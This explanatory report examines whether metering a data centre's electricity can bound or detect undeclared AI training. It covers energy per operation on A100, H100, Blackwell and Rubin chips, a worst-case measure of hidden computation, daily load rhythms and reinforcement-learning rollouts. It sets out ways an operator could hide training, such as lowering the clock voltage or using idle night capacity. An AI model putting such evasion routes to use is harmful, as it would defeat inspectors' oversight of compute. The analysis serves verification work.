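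Both marginal figures come from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When the researchers ran an 8-bit version of a real language-model layer on real text, the marginal energy rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 pJ. They tested only two configurations and warn against treating the result as a general minimum for useful work.

### Newer chips and smaller numbers

A ceiling calculated for H100s may be too low if the operator installs newer chips. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100 MW site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips: 160 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 16-bit formats, 700 × 10¹⁸ in 8-bit and 6-bit formats, and 1,400 × 10¹⁸ for training in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. For the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, the ratio to Rubin in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* implies about 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip in 4-bit training. The Blackwell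 row in the table assumes 55,000 chips.

| Chip and format | Site peak, 10¹⁸ operations a second | Energy for 10²⁶ at full utilisation | Energy at 40% | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 62 | 45 GWh | 112 GWh | 47 days |
| H100, 8-bit | 124 | 22 GWh | 56 GWh | 23 days |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | 550 | 5 GWh | 13 GWh | 5 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 160 | 17 GWh | 43 GWh | 18 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 700 | 4 GWh | 10 GWh | 4 days |
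| Rubin, 4-bit | 1,400 | 2 GWh | 5 GWh | 2 days |

Moving from H100s in 16-bit formats to Rubin in 4-bit lowers the energy needed for a given amount of training by a factor of more than 20. Most of this reduction comes from the 4-bit format, since Rubin is only about 2.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100 in 16-bit formats.

It's unclear how much of the advantage a real training run could use. These figures are manufacturers' peaks, and a run in a low-precision format typically does some of its arithmetic at higher precision. Even the 8-bit layer that Kimpson and colleagues tested used 16-bit arithmetic for part of its computation. They expect frontier training to use 16-bit formats and don't consider training in 8-bit integers a viable route to a frontier model. But NVIDIA now advertises a speed specifically for 4-bit training, so an inspector can't safely assume that an operator would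 avoid training in 4-bit formats.

The energy needed to reach a compute threshold also depends on how the rule counts operations. The executive order's threshold counted integer and floating-point operations alike, with no adjustment for precision. Under such a rule, a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one but uses a small fraction of the energy.

### Estimating operations from power

A ceiling on computation assumes the lowest plausible energy per operation. If the inspector knew the actual figure, the same measurements would give an estimate of the computation done. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the computation a site carried out with the amount its declared work can explain, and describe three ways to do it.

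One way is to count chip-hours, using the meters to establish when chips were active. The inspector divides the declared operations by the number a chip should complete in an hour at high utilisation, then looks for chip-hours left over. Suppose the example site declares 4 × 10²⁵ operations of inference in 30 days. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this accounts for 22 million of the site's 45 million chip-hours. The rest could be undeclared training, or the chips could have run the inference at 25% utilisation. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, so 25% would not be unusual. They suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, so that fewer of them fail the test.

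Another way is to convert power directly into operations, moment by moment:

total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

Operations per joule must be estimated with a model that accounts for what the chip was doing, its temperature, its cooling and its wear. As the clock speeds up, operations increase in proportion but power increases faster, so operations per joule fall. The power lost to leakage depends on whether the chip turns off unused parts. Weather can also matter. Meta reported that throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

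The third approach compares detailed power patterns, and perhaps other signals such as data traffic, with those expected from the declared work. It depends much less on total energy, but an operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern while doing more work than it declared.

Direct conversion also raises the question of which operations to count. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The metered energy covers both calculations, but a threshold may be defined by the original ones only. This doesn't invalidate a ceiling, because the original operations can't outnumber the total. An estimate, however, requires the ratio between the two, and Baker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum ratio for operators. Banning recalculation would be simpler to check but would make training considerably less efficient.

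They also warn that power measurements may only narrow the work down to several possibilities. Suppose server 1 used enough energy for 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and server 2 used enough for 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2, while really completing 200 of B on server 1 and 200 of A on server 2. The inspector can counter this by rejecting declarations that assign work so inefficiently.

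Finally, accuracy depends on where the meters are. A few standard meters can cover a whole site, but then the inspector must estimate and subtract the power used by everything other than the accelerators. Metering each chip would avoid most of the error in that estimate, but could require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues think small errors may be achievable for a given workload, but no one has yet demonstrated this at a large site against an operator who is trying to cheat.

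### Where the ceiling settles the matter

The ceiling is most convincing at small sites. A site using only H100s and 16-bit arithmetic would need at least about 20 GWh for the run, an average of 2.2 MW over a year. If it stays well below that level, it can't finish the run in a year. With Rubin chips and 4-bit training, the average needed is only about 230 kW. An inspector therefore needs to know which chips are in the building before calling a site too small to matter.

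This method also suits sites that the operator declares idle or paused, although idle servers can account for a lot of power. If all 7,840 H100 servers at the example site sat idle, they would draw 14.6 MW, or about 18 MW at the meter. An operator could switch most of them off and use the same 14.6 MW to train on about 1,840 servers. At 40% utilisation, those servers would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days without raising the meter reading. A pause is much easier to check if the servers have to be off, because the operator would then have to explain any sustained draw of several megawatts.

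Electricity measurements can also reveal undeclared chips, without an estimate of operations. If the operator of the example site declares only 50,000 H100s, their servers should draw at most about 53 MW, based on the 8.5 kW per server that Latif and colleagues recorded in their stress test. The other 27 MW would be enough for about 25,000 more chips. An inspector who allowed the rated 10.2 kW per server instead of the measured maximum would leave room for the operator to install 20% more servers than declared.

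Ruling out a hidden training run is harder at a large site with heavy permitted use. The example site uses 876 GWh a year, enough for nearly eight runs of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40% utilisation. Even if the inspector could confirm that 90% of this went to declared inference, the remaining 88 GWh would be well above the 45 GWh needed for one such run at full utilisation. Confirming the 90% is also difficult, because an operator can do the declared work with less electricity than expected and use the rest for hidden work.

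The inspector must also add up energy across sites, including when a run moves from one site to another over several months. Fifty 2 MW sites have as much power as the example site, and if the links between them didn't slow the run, they could complete it in 47 days using just over 2 GWh each. If the sites have different chips, the inspector has to convert each site's energy into a ceiling on operations before adding them. The total covers only the sites the inspector knows about. To guard against hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, Baker and colleagues propose measures such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

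## How much undeclared computation can fit inside the energy of declared work?

At a busy site, the permitted work alone may use enough electricity for several large training runs, so a ceiling on total operations does little to rule out hidden training. But the inspector also has the operator's declaration of how many operations it ran, and the energy used for those can't have powered anything else. If the inspector could subtract that energy from the meter reading, the remainder would limit how much hidden work was possible.

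The inspector doesn't know how much energy each declared operation took. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and work of that kind takes between 1 and 2 joules per unit. If the inspector measures 200 joules, they can't tell from the reading whether the operator did the declared work at 2 joules per unit or did it at 1 joule per unit and spent the other 100 joules on hidden work.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computation could be hidden this way in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which also contains the A100 measurements of energy per operation. Their calculation uses only the total energy over a period, so smoothing barely affects the result if the period is long enough.

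### What β measures

The result of the calculation is a number called β (beta):

β = most hidden operations the reading can't rule out ÷ most operations the machine could do in the declared number format

Both counts cover the same period. A β of 0.5 means the operator could have hidden half a machine's worth of work. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, and each operation counts as one in either format.

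The calculation assumes that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that the meter's random errors average out. It also assumes that the operator did the declared work, which is a large assumption because an operator who didn't could use all the energy allowed for that work on something else. A power meter can't show whether the declared work was done, so the inspector needs a separate check, such as re-running part of it or comparing a chip's electric current with recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson (2026) does in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

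The operator controls everything else that affects the reading, including the number format, the data, the clock speed and what the chips do when idle.

### Two limits on hidden work

The energy on the meter has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead covers everything that isn't arithmetic, such as idle power and cooling. To avoid accusing honest operators, the inspector raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most the declared work could have used plus the highest plausible overhead. A low reading raises no suspicion, because hidden work can only add energy.

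A dishonest operator has the most room if the declared work and the overhead use as little energy as possible while the inspector has to allow for the most. The difference is available for hidden work, which goes furthest if each hidden operation is also as cheap as possible:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

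Dividing by the machine's capacity in the declared format gives the energy limit on β:

energy limit = s × h + b

- h is the declared utilisation, meaning declared operations as a share of the machine's capacity.
- s is the range of energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation.
- b is the range of overhead energy, divided by the energy that a full machine's worth of the cheapest hidden operations would use.

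This limit rises with h, since more declared work gives more cover. But hidden work also needs time on the chips. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h:

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here γ (gamma) is the peak rate of the hidden format divided by the peak rate of the declared format. For 8-bit hidden work beside 16-bit declared work on an A100, γ is 2.

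Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. The operator decides how much work to declare, and the inspector therefore has to plan for the utilisation at which β is largest. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so the maximum is where they cross. Setting s × h + b equal to γ × (1 − h) gives

h\* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

and putting this value into either limit gives the worst case:

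β\* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

The formula holds as long as b is smaller than γ. If uncertainty in the overhead alone could account for the energy of hidden work using the full machine, the energy reading sets no limit and β\* equals γ.

### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues use these values:

- A declared 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.
- A hidden 8-bit operation takes at least 0.51 pJ.
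- Overhead varies by 41.2 W.
- γ is 2.

Then s is 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 2.14. Running only the lowest-energy hidden operations at the machine's full rate would draw 312 trillion operations per second × 0.51 pJ, or 159 W, so b is 41.2 ÷ 159, or 0.26. The limits cross at a declared utilisation of 42%, where β\* is 1.16.

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% utilisation, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations a second, which need 144 W at the low end of the range and 287 W at the high end, a difference of 143 W. Including the overhead range raises the power available for hidden work to 184 W, enough for 361 trillion operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak and would fill the remaining 58% of the chip's time.

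| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Very busy and nearly idle machines therefore offer the least room to hide work, while an ordinary utilisation of 40 or 50% is close to the worst case for an inspector. The capacity limit overstates how much an operator could hide, though, because real work at 42% utilisation usually spends much of the other 58% waiting for memory or for other chips, and hidden work can't use all of that time. Chips also fall short of their advertised peaks. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved on an A100, γ is only 1.25 and β\* falls to 0.91.

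The figure of 1.16 also depends on declared work, overhead and hidden work all using as little energy as possible at the same time on the same chip, which nobody has shown to be possible. But in a matched-energy test on a real A100, the researchers hid at least 0.41 of a machine's worth of computation without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. Given their measured ranges, the true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too much hidden computation for a meter alone to enforce a strict cap.

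### Where the ranges come from

The 16-bit range is narrow (1.10 to 2.19 pJ) only because the calculation assumes the inspector has already confirmed the number format of the declared work. Format alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Once the format is fixed, the energy varies only with data values (by a factor of 1.88) and memory location (1.04). The combined expected spread is a factor of 1.96, and the researchers measured 2.00.

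Energy use depends on data values because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip. The researchers tried six kinds of data, from all zeros to a checkerboard pattern in which every bit of an operand flips at each step. Random numbers, in which about half the bits flip, used roughly as much energy as the checkerboard. Real data should therefore usually fall near the high end of the energy range, and reaching the low end requires data full of zeros or repeated values.

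Earlier experiments found effects of a similar size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which an A100 multiplying 64-bit matrices drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so it used about 1.74 times the energy per operation. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the newer H100 and H200, the choice of data changed a chip's power draw by up to 100 W.

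The small effect of memory location is less reassuring. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times after fetching it, so fetching adds little to the total energy. Kimpson and colleagues expect location to matter much more for work that spends most of its time moving data. Generating text from a language model is work of that kind, and it is what the operator of an inference site would declare, so the range for such a site could be wider than the one in the calculation.

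To estimate the overhead, the researchers measured an A100's power draw in five idle states. It ranged from 62.9 W before any program had started to 96.2 W just after a heavy job, then fell to 76.5 W as the chip settled. They widened the range by 5% at each end, to 59.8 to 101.0 W, to allow for error in the chip's own power readings. The 0.51 pJ figure for hidden work is the statistical lower limit on the extra energy of an 8-bit operation on zeros.

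### What further checks achieve

The inspector can reduce β\* by narrowing the ranges or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The table adds these checks cumulatively. The last column applies each β\* to the 16-bit capacity of the example site's 62,700 H100s to show how long 10²⁶ hidden operations would take. These times are only illustrative because the bound comes from a single A100.

| Check or assumption added | What changes | β\* | Time to hide 10²⁶ operations |
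|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of declared work checked | Declared range is 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | 16 days |
| Declared work re-run, with its clock speed known | Declared range shrinks to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 55 days |
| Hidden work assumed to resemble measured transformer blocks | Lowest hidden energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 263 days |
| Overhead limited to that of a working chip | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 316 days |

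The inspector can re-run the declared computation, with its real data, on separate hardware and measure its energy use. The operator can then no longer claim that the data takes more energy to process than it does. If the inspector's hardware matched the operator's perfectly, s would be zero and β\* would fall to 0.26, all of it from the overhead.

No two chips match exactly, so Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ. Three other A100s matched the first to within 2 or 3%, or about 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, which would give a β\* of 0.29 to 0.32. The researchers suppose that the uncertainty might be 0.2 pJ if the inspector's chips came from a different maker, which would give a β\* of 0.54. Larger samples suggest that three chips may understate the variation. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports that the performance of nominally identical chips at five computing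 centres varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. Those figures are for speed rather than energy per operation, but much of the variation came from how each chip managed its power.

Re-running declared work also requires far more access than metering does. The inspector needs the operator's model, code and data, which are trade or state secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running only parts of the declared programs, on a secure cluster or with other technology that keeps the contents confidential.

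The hidden operations that use the least energy in the calculation multiply zeros by zeros, and no one would break an agreement to do that. A more realistic minimum comes from an 8-bit transformer block, the unit that language models repeat many times, which Kimpson and colleagues ran on real text. It used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the 0.51 pJ for multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

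This assumption lowers β\* by a larger factor than any other step in the table. Even without re-running, using 2.53 pJ in the formula with the original declared range would lower β\* to about 0.40.

But the same paper gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Ordinary 16-bit multiplication, even on the data that took the most energy, used 2.19 pJ per operation including idle power. Subtracting the idle share leaves roughly 1.8 pJ, which is less than the 8-bit block used. The researchers expect hidden frontier training to use 16-bit formats. If that training consisted mostly of large, efficient multiplications at 1.8 pJ, β\* after re-running would be about 0.10 instead of 0.071. The difference is modest, but it shows that the third row of the table doesn't cover every useful computation.

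A weaker assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit formats, on any data. The lowest hidden energy then rises to 0.76 pJ and γ falls to 1. This gives a β\* of 0.66 with the format check alone, or 0.23 with re-running as well.

The original overhead range includes a chip that hasn't yet started a program. A chip that splits the period between declared and hidden work is never in that state. Excluding the states that don't apply raises the lowest idle reading from 62.9 to 73.4 W and narrows the range to 31.3 W. This alone lowers the initial β\* only from 1.16 to 1.12, but it matters at the end, when overhead accounts for about two thirds of what remains. If the inspector could measure the overhead directly and trust the result, β\* would be about 0.030.

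### Why re-running depends on the clock

The figure falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the declared work ran, because clock speed indicates voltage. Kimpson and colleagues assume a factor of about 1.5 for voltage, which corresponds to the voltage varying by about 10% in either direction.

Suppose the inspector re-runs the declared work at high voltage and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. The operator may have run the same work at low voltage for 1.46 pJ. If the inspector can't tell which voltage the operator used, the alarm has to allow for 2.19 pJ, which leaves 0.73 pJ per declared operation for hidden work. With that range, the formula gives a β\* of 0.99. The researchers also conclude that re-running the work without knowing the clock leaves β\* at about 1, so the re-run would help the inspector very little.

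The starting figure of 1.16 is optimistic. The researchers didn't have permission to set the A100's clock, which stayed within 3% of one speed while they measured declared work. An operator who could lower the voltage might reduce the low end of the range from 1.10 to about 0.73 pJ, and β\* would then start at 1.28. Re-running would achieve slightly more by comparison, but would still leave room for about a whole machine's worth of undeclared computation.

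The factor of 1.5 is an estimate from typical voltages, but other measurements suggest it is plausible. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) reports that reducing one GPU's clock from 2,842 to 180 MHz cut the energy for each generated piece of text by an average of 42%, a factor of about 1.7. That energy includes idle power, so this isn't a direct measurement of the same quantity. In the H100 and H200 tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, raising the power limit from 500 to 700 W, a change any operator can make, increased power by 40% but performance by only about 21%. Each operation therefore used about 16% more energy.

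An inspector could learn the clock speed from a chip report that the operator couldn't forge, a site policy of locking the clocks, or an external sensor. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use. Only the first row of the table is therefore close to what an inspector can do now, and the last three show what might be possible in future. Even the first row depends on a way to check the format of the declared work.

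### From one A100 to a real site

All of the bound's energy figures come from the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Newer chips gain more speed from number formats with fewer bits. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion operations a second in a 4-bit format and 1,930 trillion in a 16-bit one, which makes γ about 4. With the A100's energy figures otherwise unchanged, β\* would rise from 1.16 to 1.56.

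The energy figures would change too, probably in the operator's favour. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that one Blackwell chip drew about 17 W in a 4-bit test and 46 W in an 8-bit one. The formula still applies to such chips, but the inspector would need new measurements for every chip model in the building.

Even for the A100, the ranges cover only what the researchers tried. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* presents β\* as a cautious upper limit, which is right if the ranges include everything an operator could do. Some evidence suggests they don't. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists an A100 drawing 173 W on dense 16-bit multiplication, using the equivalent of about 0.56 pJ per operation. That is about half the 1.10 pJ that Kimpson and colleagues took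 as the minimum for declared 16-bit work, and it is below their 0.76 pJ for hidden 16-bit work even though it includes idle power. A test of single instructions needn't fetch fresh data from memory, so it may not correspond to any useful computation. Still, if the lowest energy for hidden 8-bit work were half of 0.51 pJ, β\* would be about 1.5.

The researchers also read energy from a counter on the chip. An inspector couldn't trust this counter because the operator controls the chip, but the researchers used it as a laboratory instrument. Its accuracy is uncertain because NVIDIA publishes no figure for it on the A100, and the 5% allowance comes from the power readings of much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power sensors of the A100 and H100 sample only 25% of the running time, but NVIDIA doesn't document whether the energy counter has the same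 gaps. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same operation continuously for about 1.5 seconds in each of the main measurements, so gaps of a fraction of a second should matter less than they would with a changing load.

No one has yet worked out the bound for a whole site, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the general case as an open question. If every chip were identical and used the same formats, the energy and capacity limits would add up across chips, and the formula would apply to their average utilisation. But a real site may contain several kinds of chip, and the operator can choose which of them do the declared work and in which format. Some chips may also be switched off, with an overhead far below anything in the A100's range.

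A meter outside the building also records electricity that never reaches a chip. At the example site, each H100 is rated at 700 W, but the site draws about 1,600 W per chip, and the other 900 W counts as overhead. In the last row of the table, another 10 W of uncertainty per chip would raise β\* from 0.059 back to 0.071, cancelling the benefit of pinning the overhead. To avoid that, the inspector would have to know the overhead to within about 1%.

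## Does a steady load with no daily rhythm show that a site is training?

The limits on hidden computation worked out so far use the total energy on the meter over weeks or months. Hourly readings also show when the site used that energy, which might help distinguish training from inference without any figure for energy per operation. The argument has four premises:

1. People send most of the requests that an inference site handles.
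2. People sleep, so they send fewer requests at night.
3. The site's power falls when requests fall.
4. A training run has no users to wait for, so it keeps the chips busy day and night.

If all four are true, a site that draws close to its maximum power at every hour is probably training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems these sites cause, similarly says that training, viewed hour by hour, resembles a large and fairly firm industrial load, while inference has pronounced daily and weekly patterns.

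A cheap meter is enough to check a site's load for a daily rhythm, and equipment sized to smooth the repeated power swings of training stores far too little energy to change a daily pattern.

### How far demand falls at night

Demand from people falls at night. In *DynamoLLM*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of requests to two Microsoft Azure services, counting tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. The conversation service handled 3.3 times as many tokens per second at its busiest as at its quietest. For the coding service the ratio was 34.6, with low load at night and much lower load at weekends.

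*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) gives a ratio of 2.6 for a public inference marketplace. That figure compares the hours of the day over 30 days, so it leaves out the weekend dips that widen the Azure ratios and is probably the better guide to an ordinary daily rhythm.

The rhythm also seems to last. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) publishes a record of 6.1 billion requests to one inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The popular models and the types of request changed a lot over the year, but traffic still peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time and fell overnight and at weekends.

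Requests from software are less regular. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 days of traffic from a regional Azure provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat use rose in working hours and fell at night. Requests through the API, the interface that other programs use, arrived in irregular bursts with no daily cycle, and the researchers suggest that they may be automated. About 95% of the successful requests came through the API, so the assumption that people send most requests does not hold for this provider.

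The evidence on automated traffic is mixed, though. *WarmServe* (2025) examined the BurstGPT data and three other records and found that the load peaks of individual models were periodic in all four. A simple predictor based on previous days and recent windows forecast the peaks with 92.7% average accuracy. Programs that people start during the working day could produce a daily pattern even if no one types the individual requests.

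### Two measures of flatness

An inspector could measure how steady a load is with its load factor:

load factor = mean power ÷ peak power

A perfectly constant load has a load factor of 1. It is easy to calculate, but any variation affects it, including a single unusual hour or the gradual installation of new chips.

The second measure, the 24-hour component, isolates the daily rhythm. The inspector takes hourly readings P₁ to P_N over a whole number of days and finds the 24-hour sine wave that fits them best:

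a = (2 ÷ N) × Σ Pₖ cos(2πk ÷ 24)

b = (2 ÷ N) × Σ Pₖ sin(2πk ÷ 24)

daily swing = 2 × √(a² + b²)

The daily swing is the height of the fitted wave from trough to peak. The inspector can divide it by the mean power to compare sites. a and b also give the hour at which the wave peaks. If an operator says its users are in Europe but the load peaks in the middle of the European night, the inspector has a reason to ask why.

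A month of readings is enough to detect a small daily rhythm. If the example site's load varied independently by 5 MW from hour to hour, 30 days of readings would give the daily swing to within about 0.5 MW. Real loads often stay high or low for several hours at a time, so the estimate would be somewhat less precise.

Every site's load should swing at least slightly over the day, because the power used for cooling changes with the outdoor temperature. If the 20 MW that the example site uses for cooling and losses varied by a tenth, the site's load would swing by about 2 MW even during a steady training run.

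### From requests to watts

Power varies less than demand because waiting servers still draw power. Stojkovic and colleagues measured eight H100s, which drew 550 W when idle and 880 W with a model loaded. Power rose less than proportionally as requests increased.

For a rough estimate, take the version of the example site with 7,840 H100 servers, which would draw about 18 MW at the meter if every server were idle. Suppose it draws 100 MW at peak demand and its power follows a straight line in between:

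power at the meter = 18 MW + 82 MW × (demand ÷ peak demand)

With the marketplace's peak-to-trough ratio of 2.6, demand falls to 38% of its peak at night, and power falls from 100 MW to 50 MW. If demand follows a sine wave, mean power is 75 MW and the load factor is 0.75. Over the week, the load factor would be 0.66 for the Azure conversation service and 0.47 for the coding service. All three loads are easy to distinguish from a constant load.

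But assuming that power rises in a straight line with requests probably overstates the daily power swing at some sites. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) sent steady streams of requests to a four-H100 server running a 70-billion-parameter language model. Its power levelled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 requests a second. Such a server would draw almost the same power around the clock if it received 65 requests a second by day and 25 by night, the same ratio of 2.6.

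The size of the daily rhythm therefore depends on how the operator distributes the work. Packing the night's requests onto a few servers and leaving the rest idle produces a clear rhythm, while spreading them over every server can hide most of it. The operator may do either for reasons unrelated to inspection, since packing saves energy and spreading gives users faster answers.

The largest public dataset suggests that mixed fleets can draw very steady power. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the hourly power of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba over 185 days, in a fleet that ran training, live inference, offline inference and development work. The fleet's power varied by an average of 6% within each day. When Li averaged each hour of the day over the whole period, the highest and lowest hours differed by 3%.

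The same fleet had a load factor of only 0.82, which makes its load look much less steady. The load factor was this low because average power grew by 39% from the first week to the last. An inspector should therefore calculate the load factor separately for each day or week.

The Alibaba records contain no power readings, so Li calculated power from how busy the GPUs were. Li assumed that a GPU serving live requests draws at least 43% of its rated power, even when it does little work. This assumption creates some of the flatness, although it is consistent with the general finding that serving power falls less than demand.

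### Is training any steadier?

A single large training run should draw very steady power from hour to hour. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives training a load factor of 98.7% over a day, compared with 92.3% for inference and 95.4% for a mixture. But a load-shape tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory generated all three profiles, so they are planners' expectations, not measurements.

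Vercellino and colleagues also cite measurements of cloud data centres by Patel and colleagues. At peak load, training left about 3% of the available power unused, and inference about 21%. This supports the idea that training runs close to full power, but it doesn't show how steady the load is between peaks.

A site with many small training jobs may be no steadier than an inference site. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning, using measured power profiles and job patterns from a laboratory in Shanghai. They compared it with a 1 MW inference site based on Azure request patterns. With 80% of servers in use on average, the peak-to-average ratios imply load factors of 0.81 for training and 0.83 for inference. At 40%, both load factors were about 0.49.

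The training site also had a daily rhythm because people submit the jobs, and submissions tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m. At high utilisation this rhythm faded because jobs queued for servers and ran through the night. The inference site's rhythm faded as well, but at 80% utilisation the site failed to serve about 15% of requests, which a real operator would be unlikely to accept.

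A steady load is therefore as much a sign of a full site as of a training site. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses one nearly constant load profile to represent either a continuous training run on every server or a well-scheduled mixture of jobs.

### Honest reasons for a flat load

Operators have a strong reason to keep accelerators busy at night, because idle ones earn nothing. A site whose live demand varies by a factor of 2.6 leaves about 31% of its peak computing capacity unused over a day. If customers or internal teams have work that can wait, the operator can run it on that capacity, which flattens the load.

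According to *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, the major providers sell a batch service that completes work within a day at half the standard price, and one provider has charged less in off-peak hours. *Valve* (2026) describes a production system that runs offline inference on the same GPUs as live serving. It does so because operators reserve so much capacity for bursts of live requests that the GPUs are underused on average. Batch inference is an ordinary commercial product in 2026, but prices and software don't show what share of computation it uses.

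Developers also use models to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other outputs that they later use to train another model. This is offline work of the same kind. It can run at any hour and keep every chip busy. Outsiders would find its volume hard to estimate because developers often generate the data for their own use.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and can keep working while its user sleeps. Nixon and colleagues found that the typical time between a user's requests fell towards early 2026, and they suggest that agents may be part of the reason. About half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second, faster than anyone could type. Demand on the platform still followed a daily rhythm after these changes, so agents hadn't flattened it by April 2026.

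**Users in several time zones.** Two equal groups of users whose days are h hours apart produce a combined daily swing smaller by a factor of

cos(π × h ÷ 24)

than if they all lived in the same place. San Francisco and London are eight hours apart, so combining them halves the swing. Groups 12 hours apart cancel it completely, as do three equal groups spaced eight hours apart. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) includes this kind of routing in its scheduling model, where any of an operator's sites may serve any live request. But even an international service won't have a flat load if most of its users live in a few neighbouring time zones.

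*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* reports that operators typically contract for enough capacity to cover their highest theoretical demand. An operator that must pay for unused capacity has another reason to keep the site busy. Large customers also often pay a charge based on their highest draw, so a constant load lowers their average price per megawatt-hour. It's unclear how much work operators move to the night because of these charges, which encourage steady training as much as steady inference.

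The Alibaba fleet suggests that a load can be flat without deliberate scheduling. Li found that new high-priority training and offline inference jobs that had waited at least an hour accounted for only 0.008 MW on average, so the operator doesn't seem to have held back much work for quiet hours. The load was flat mainly because the operator kept nearly all the GPUs allocated to jobs, and those GPUs drew substantial power even when lightly used.

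A dishonest operator could also fill the night with hidden training. If the example site used the spare 31% of its H100 capacity this way, at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 150 days. It would have to shrink each morning and grow each evening, which would be awkward for synchronous training. But on hourly readings alone, the site would look the same as one that filled its nights with batch work.

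### Reinforcement learning

The argument also depends on training and inference being separate activities. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, uses the same kind of computation as serving users.

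*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how this time was divided when two language models were trained to act as agents on 16 NVIDIA H800 chips. Rollouts took more than 70% of the total. The rest included the weight updates and the transfer of new weights to the chips that generate the next rollouts. An inspector who could observe only what the chips were doing at a given moment would therefore count most of the run as inference.

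The power pattern should differ from that of the large synchronous runs described earlier. At least three quarters of the attempts finished in the first 30% of the rollout time, and many chips then waited for the slowest attempts. The smaller model's rollouts took about 7 to 10 minutes, depending on the number of chips. In a run of this kind, power would probably rise and fall slowly over several minutes, with the one-second cadence appearing only during the updates. Power averaged over an hour could still be flat.

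The researchers measured small models in a setup where updates wait for all the rollouts to finish. Developers can instead overlap rollouts and updates, which would reduce the idle time and make the load steadier.

Gao and colleagues then ran rollouts on GPUs that were already serving live users. In a replay of a day's production traffic, those GPUs used on average only 19% of their computing capacity. Their system sends rollouts to these GPUs when they have room and prioritizes live requests when those surge. It improved training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems limited to a fixed set of GPUs.

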